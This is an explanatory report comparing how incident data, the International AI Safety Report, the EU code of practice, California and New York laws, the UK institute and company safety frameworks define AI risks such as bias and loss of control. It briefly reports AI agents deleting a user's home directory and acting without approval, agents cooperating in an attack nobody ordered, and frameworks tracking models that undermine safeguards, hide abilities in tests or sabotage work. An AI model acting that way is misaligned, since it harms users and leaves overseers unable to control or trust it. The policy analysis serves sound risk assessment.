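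The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of the 24 types of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository, partly covered eight and missed three. The missing types included the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems, which few people would report as something that had recently happened to them. The Reddit categories included cyberattacks but not weapons development.

The posts added detail that expert lists lack. Delivery drivers complained about unpredictable pay algorithms, and others grieved when a company discontinued or changed their AI companion. User frustration was the largest category, at 45 percent of posts, followed by false or inaccurate output at 16 percent and psychological distress at 14 percent. A post could belong to several categories, and many of the frustrated users described ordinary product faults.

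Some posts described small-scale versions of the failures in the 2026 tests. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their computer's entire home directory. Posts about agents taking actions that users hadn't approved or couldn't stop in time rose steeply in early 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. This is some evidence that failures to control agents vary widely in severity, although the increase in posts could simply mean that more people were using agents.

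Extinction appears in this record mainly as a cause of anxiety. Rowe and colleagues excluded hypothetical harms unless the writer clearly expressed distress about them, and one of their subcategories is "AI-Induced Anxiety and Existential Distress". Someone who lies awake worrying about superintelligence therefore counts as psychologically harmed by AI. That may be a reasonable way to classify the distress, but it provides no evidence about whether the fear is justified.

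The filter also made mistakes. In a check of 100 posts, 15 of the 50 that the model had selected didn't describe AI harm, and one of the 50 it had rejected did. If those rates held for all the posts, about 170,000 of the selected posts wouldn't describe AI harm, and the model would have missed roughly 100,000 that did. The second figure is very uncertain because it depends on a single post.

News coverage has different gaps. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* compared articles from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, using the repository's seven broad domains. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6 percent of the South African articles and 25.1 percent of the Israeli ones. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 25.9 percent of the articles from Israel and 15.5 percent of those from India. This difference could reflect what editors consider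 news, so it doesn't show that Indian AI systems discriminate less.

Harms from the way people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much, received the least news coverage overall and appeared in no more than 10.8 percent of articles in any country. On Reddit, psychological distress, which includes dependence on AI, was the third-largest category. The categories don't match exactly, but the difference suggests that a government relying only on news reports could overlook a common private harm.

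Counts by category can also hide very different complaints. In the United States, 36.1 percent of articles from right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination or toxic content, compared with 24.9 percent from left-wing ones. The right-wing outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives, while the left-wing outlets wrote about a pregnant Black woman whom police arrested after a false facial recognition match and about mortgage algorithms that rejected applicants of color. In coverage of AI system safety, left-wing outlets emphasized unreliable products, while right-wing outlets emphasized extinction or loss of control.

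### Harms that leave no record

All of these sources depend on somebody noticing the harm and reporting it. A Black patient whom the health algorithm passed over could hardly have known that healthier white patients had received the same score. Researchers found the pattern because they could compare the records of thousands of patients. Harm from an algorithm that outsiders can't examine may never enter a database.

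Even companies with complete records can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, missed a break-in from January 2026 because it left out a set of tests that also had internet access. The company found the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Few organizations would search that thoroughly, and those that publish what they find may look more dangerous than those that never check.

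Reddit users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The news study covered only articles in English, and its researchers could retrieve the text of just 17.5 percent of the relevant links, partly because of paywalls. People who speak other languages or have little internet access are therefore likely to be underrepresented in both, even though they may have the most trouble getting their complaints heard.

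Incident databases can't show how large the risk of human extinction is, because nobody would be left to report one. They will contain no extinctions whether the danger is large or small, so researchers can only look for events that might come earlier. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" in an essay for Planned Obsolescence, and suggested that it might be the last. The attack is good evidence that agents can cooperate in serious harm that nobody ordered. It is much weaker evidence that they could keep control once people tried to stop them, or that the damage would be permanent.

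A gradual catastrophe might appear in incident databases only as many separate harms. If people slowly lost control of the economy to AI systems, the databases could fill with reports of layoffs, automated decisions that nobody could appeal, and companies that nobody could hold accountable. Each report might be correctly filed as an economic harm or a failure of accountability, with no entry for the loss of control itself.

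## Which risks official reports, laws and company policies include

Some harms, such as the bias in the US health algorithm, go unnoticed until somebody looks for them. Official reports, laws and company policies can prompt people to look by naming the risks that someone has to study or test for. When a text includes a risk, its writers probably thought dealing with it was their job. They may have omitted other risks because they thought them minor or already handled by another law or agency.

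### The International AI Safety Report

After Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, governments backed a regular scientific review of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 30 countries nominate advisers. An early version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Both full editions kept these groups but filled them differently:

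| Group | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability; bias; loss of control | Unreliability; loss of control |
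| Systemic risks | Job losses; a global divide in AI research; market concentration; environmental damage; privacy; copyright | Job losses; weaker human autonomy |

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) classified both bias and loss of control as malfunctions, because both can cause harm that no user intended. Bias was already well established, while loss of control was hypothetical. Experts' views on how likely it was in the next several years ranged from implausible to likely.

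*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) dropped the section on bias and kept the one on loss of control. It narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because policymakers most need help where scientific understanding is weakest. It left bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to other assessments, such as one by a new United Nations scientific panel.

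This reason only partly explains the omission. The 2025 edition described new research that found subtler forms of bias in general-purpose AI, so bias also raised unanswered questions at the frontier. The 2026 edition still covers well-documented harms such as scams and fake intimate images. But the change doesn't look like a victory for people who care only about extreme risks, because Kasirzadeh and Kapoor belonged to the writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser, although contributors didn't have to endorse everything in the report.

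The "emerging" label also covers risks that aren't extreme. The new section on autonomy deals with people who think less critically when they rely on AI, and with users of AI companions who become lonelier. Neither edition has a category for extinction. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, but they considered only evidence published before December 2025, which excluded the 2026 break-ins.

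### Systemic risk in EU law

In the international report, "systemic risk" means harm from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. Under the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, a systemic risk has three features:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
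- It can spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model.

The international report therefore classifies loss of control as a malfunction, while EU law classifies it as a systemic risk. The report classifies job losses as a systemic risk, but EU law does so only if they meet all three conditions.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. According to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and ensure cybersecurity. The European Commission released a voluntary code of practice on July 10, 2025, to help companies comply, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed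 that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

The final text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies that sign it to assess four risks in every case:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons*: the model makes attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
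- *Cyber offense*: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A company first lists the other risks its model might pose, drawing on examples that include discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, false content and concentration of power. It then decides which of these are systemic and fully analyzes only those.

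If a model gives worse career advice to people who write in African American English, its developer has to consider whether this is a systemic risk. If much weaker models do the same, the developer could conclude that the problem isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and do nothing more about it under the code. It couldn't dismiss the risk of cyberattacks this way, even if its model was fairly bad at hacking.

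### The drafting dispute over discrimination

An earlier draft of the code put discrimination on the compulsory list, but in the third draft, from March 2025, the drafters moved it to a list of optional risks. They argued that the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and that other laws or other parts of the Act could deal better with the optional risks.

Fortune (2025) reported that some of the Act's negotiators wrote to the Commission to complain that the draft presented mandatory duties as "entirely voluntary", and that they worried the Commission was trying to please the Trump administration. Campaign groups also protested in a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), that measures against child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images had become voluntary.

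Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) argued in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that risks to rights can arise simply because many people use a model. Caroli had helped write the Act as a parliamentary staffer. The three saw the change as a sign of corporate pressure, and recalled a participant at a drafting workshop who spoke of reducing requirements so that Europe wouldn't miss out on AI innovation. That is some evidence of a commercial motive, but it doesn't show that the drafters' legal argument was wrong.

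The law gives each side some support. Its definition requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, but one of its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, includes harmful bias and discrimination among the examples. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, tried to meet the drafters' test in a longer response, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It cited research finding that larger language models can become more prejudiced against African American English even as they understand it better. This is a stronger argument than pointing to the number of users, because it links the discrimination to the scale that makes a model more capable.

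CDT also examined the other laws that the drafters had in mind:

- *The AI Act's rules for AI systems* cover high-risk products such as hiring software. A product built on a powerful model may fall outside them, and a company that makes such a product usually can't redesign the model inside it.
- *The General Data Protection Regulation* limits the use of personal data, but regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a particular model.
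- *The Digital Services Act* requires checks for risks to fundamental rights only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- *The Digital Markets Act* covers only companies that the EU has designated as "gatekeepers", and doesn't require them to assess such risks.

The most serious gap is between the developer of a model and the company that builds a product on it. A small firm that sells hiring software might have a legal duty to check for bias and discover that the bias comes from the model. It might not know what data the developer used, and it couldn't retrain the model. In its response to the third draft, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators test once rather than separately in every vehicle. The comparison works well for a defect in the model but less well for discrimination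 that comes from how an employer uses the software.

The final code partly addresses the critics' objections. It no longer labels discrimination as optional, and it lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk. But discrimination is still not one of the four risks that every company has to assess.

### Two subjects in one legislature

California's lawmakers have mostly addressed bias and catastrophic risks separately. Legislative staff wrote the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's background paper, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), for a hearing that May. The paper treats the two technologies in its title as separate subjects.

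Automated decision systems predict how people will behave and help decide who gets a job, a home or bail. The staff described the main dangers as discrimination and tools that don't work. Amazon, for example, abandoned a hiring tool that had learned to exclude women because most of the résumés it was trained on came from men. A bill then before the legislature, AB 1018, would have let people opt out of such systems, correct their data and appeal decisions.

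The staff discussed weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control as risks of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. They called these risks speculative and remote for now but possibly "catastrophic or even existential". They also discussed remedies, including safety tests, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

The division makes sense for many of the remedies. A right of appeal can help a rejected rental applicant but not the victims of an engineered plague. Both halves of the paper favor independent audits, but the audits involve different work. An auditor of hiring software has to choose among about 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which conflict, while an auditor of a frontier model tries to elicit dangerous abilities.

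The division works less well when an employer uses a frontier model to screen applicants. The staff followed the 2025 international report in listing bias among the malfunctions of frontier models, but hardly mentioned it again when they discussed how to make those models safer. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. He complained that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

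### What counts as a catastrophe in California and New York

SB 1047 would have covered "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", and defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

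- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere, harm from lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that the model didn't materially contribute to.

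SB 53 sets a low threshold for "catastrophic". The Delphi panel's threshold of 1 million deaths was 20,000 times as high. An explosion that killed 60 people could qualify under SB 53, though it would be far smaller than an existential catastrophe.

The list of causes narrows the law more than the threshold does. If the gang in the hospital case directed its stolen model throughout the cyberattack, the attack would probably have had meaningful human oversight and might not count, even if more than 50 patients died. Biased hiring software wouldn't count either, however many people it kept out of work. The requirement of a single incident also excludes gradual disempowerment.

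New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different definition. The act defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction or from an AI model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The developer was responsible for harm inflicted by another person only if the developer's activities had made that harm substantially easier or more likely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. In 2026 those amendments brought New York's definition into line with California's, including the threshold of 50 people. Neither state's definition mentions extinction, bias or misinformation.

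### From safety to security in Britain

When the British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it planned tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination as well as for dangerous capabilities and loss of control. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on serious risks to security, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also created a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse.

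Kyle said the institute's work would not change and the new focus would protect people from those who wanted to use AI against them. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's remit and left many harms to people and society unaddressed. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, also objected that the change downgraded ethical concerns.

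Kyle made the announcement a few days after US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Britain may have wanted to please Washington, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

The experiments on public opinion found little sign that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. In this case, a government body did drop a present harm from its priorities, but it cited security, not extinction, as the reason. The institute also took on more work on fraud and child abuse, which are present harms too. Its priorities now mostly include crimes and threats to national security and exclude unfair treatment by employers, lenders and public agencies.

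### Risks in company safety frameworks

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The frameworks describe how each company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. A typical framework sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one.

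In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Bias would be excluded at least because it is not new. OpenAI lists some behaviors related to loss of control, such as undermining safeguards and hiding abilities during tests, as subjects for further research.

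OpenAI also tracked persuasion until 2025, when it removed the category and said it would handle the problem through its other policies, including limits on political campaigning. Five months later, in September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. That version also covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research, and misaligned AI that could undermine human control. Two companies with similar products made opposite decisions about the same risk, which suggests that these categories depend partly on how a company organizes its work.

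Anthropic's original 2023 policy ranked models by their potential for catastrophic misuse and their ability to act autonomously. Version 3, from February 2026, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for models that have the opportunity to commit serious sabotage, and for AI that automates research. It has no formal threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities.

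None of the three frameworks has a category for bias. Anthropic and OpenAI have published results of bias tests when they released new models, but companies usually don't commit in advance to act on a poor score. Crossing a threshold in a framework, by contrast, can delay a release until safeguards are ready.

### Neglect or coverage by other law

The table shows which risks each text or institution explicitly includes.

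| Source | Bias | Misinformation | Cyberattacks | Weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2025 edition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 edition | No section | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU code, 2025 | To consider | Manipulation compulsory; false content to consider | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | No | No | If the AI acts without human oversight | Yes | Yes |
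| UK institute since 2025 | Not a focus | Not in the announcement | Yes | Yes | Yes, in its research |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Self-improvement; related behaviors under research |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No | Manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No | No | No formal threshold | Yes | Sabotage and automated research |

Weapons appear in every row of the table, but bias appears in only two. These sources all concern advanced general-purpose AI, and lawmakers have mostly dealt with bias elsewhere, so its absence from the other rows doesn't mean that governments have lost interest in discrimination.

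*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. It sorts the harms that AI policy might address into six groups: misinformation, bias, privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm. There is no separate group for extinction. Illinois has a law against discriminatory AI in hiring, and California has similar rules for automated employment systems. SB 53 therefore leaves out bias mostly because other laws and rules cover it.

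Some of the other laws are weaker than they look. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but delayed it until at least June 2026, and Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill. To limit misinformation, more than half the states restrict deceptive AI-generated campaign material, but federal courts have blocked the laws in California and Hawaii because they could suppress constitutionally protected speech such as satire.

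In March 2026, members of the European Parliament voted to delay parts of the AI Act, according to the Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. They also wanted to let companies process personal data to find and correct bias, which could make the remaining rules more effective. But while a delay lasts, a developer can't reasonably leave discrimination out of its own assessment on the grounds that the postponed rules cover it.

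The British omission is harder to explain as a division of labor. Britain's Equality Act already bans discrimination by employers and service providers, but it doesn't give anyone the institute's technical staff or early access to new models. A tribunal can compensate someone an employer rejected unfairly, but it can't test a model for the same bias before thousands of employers start using it.
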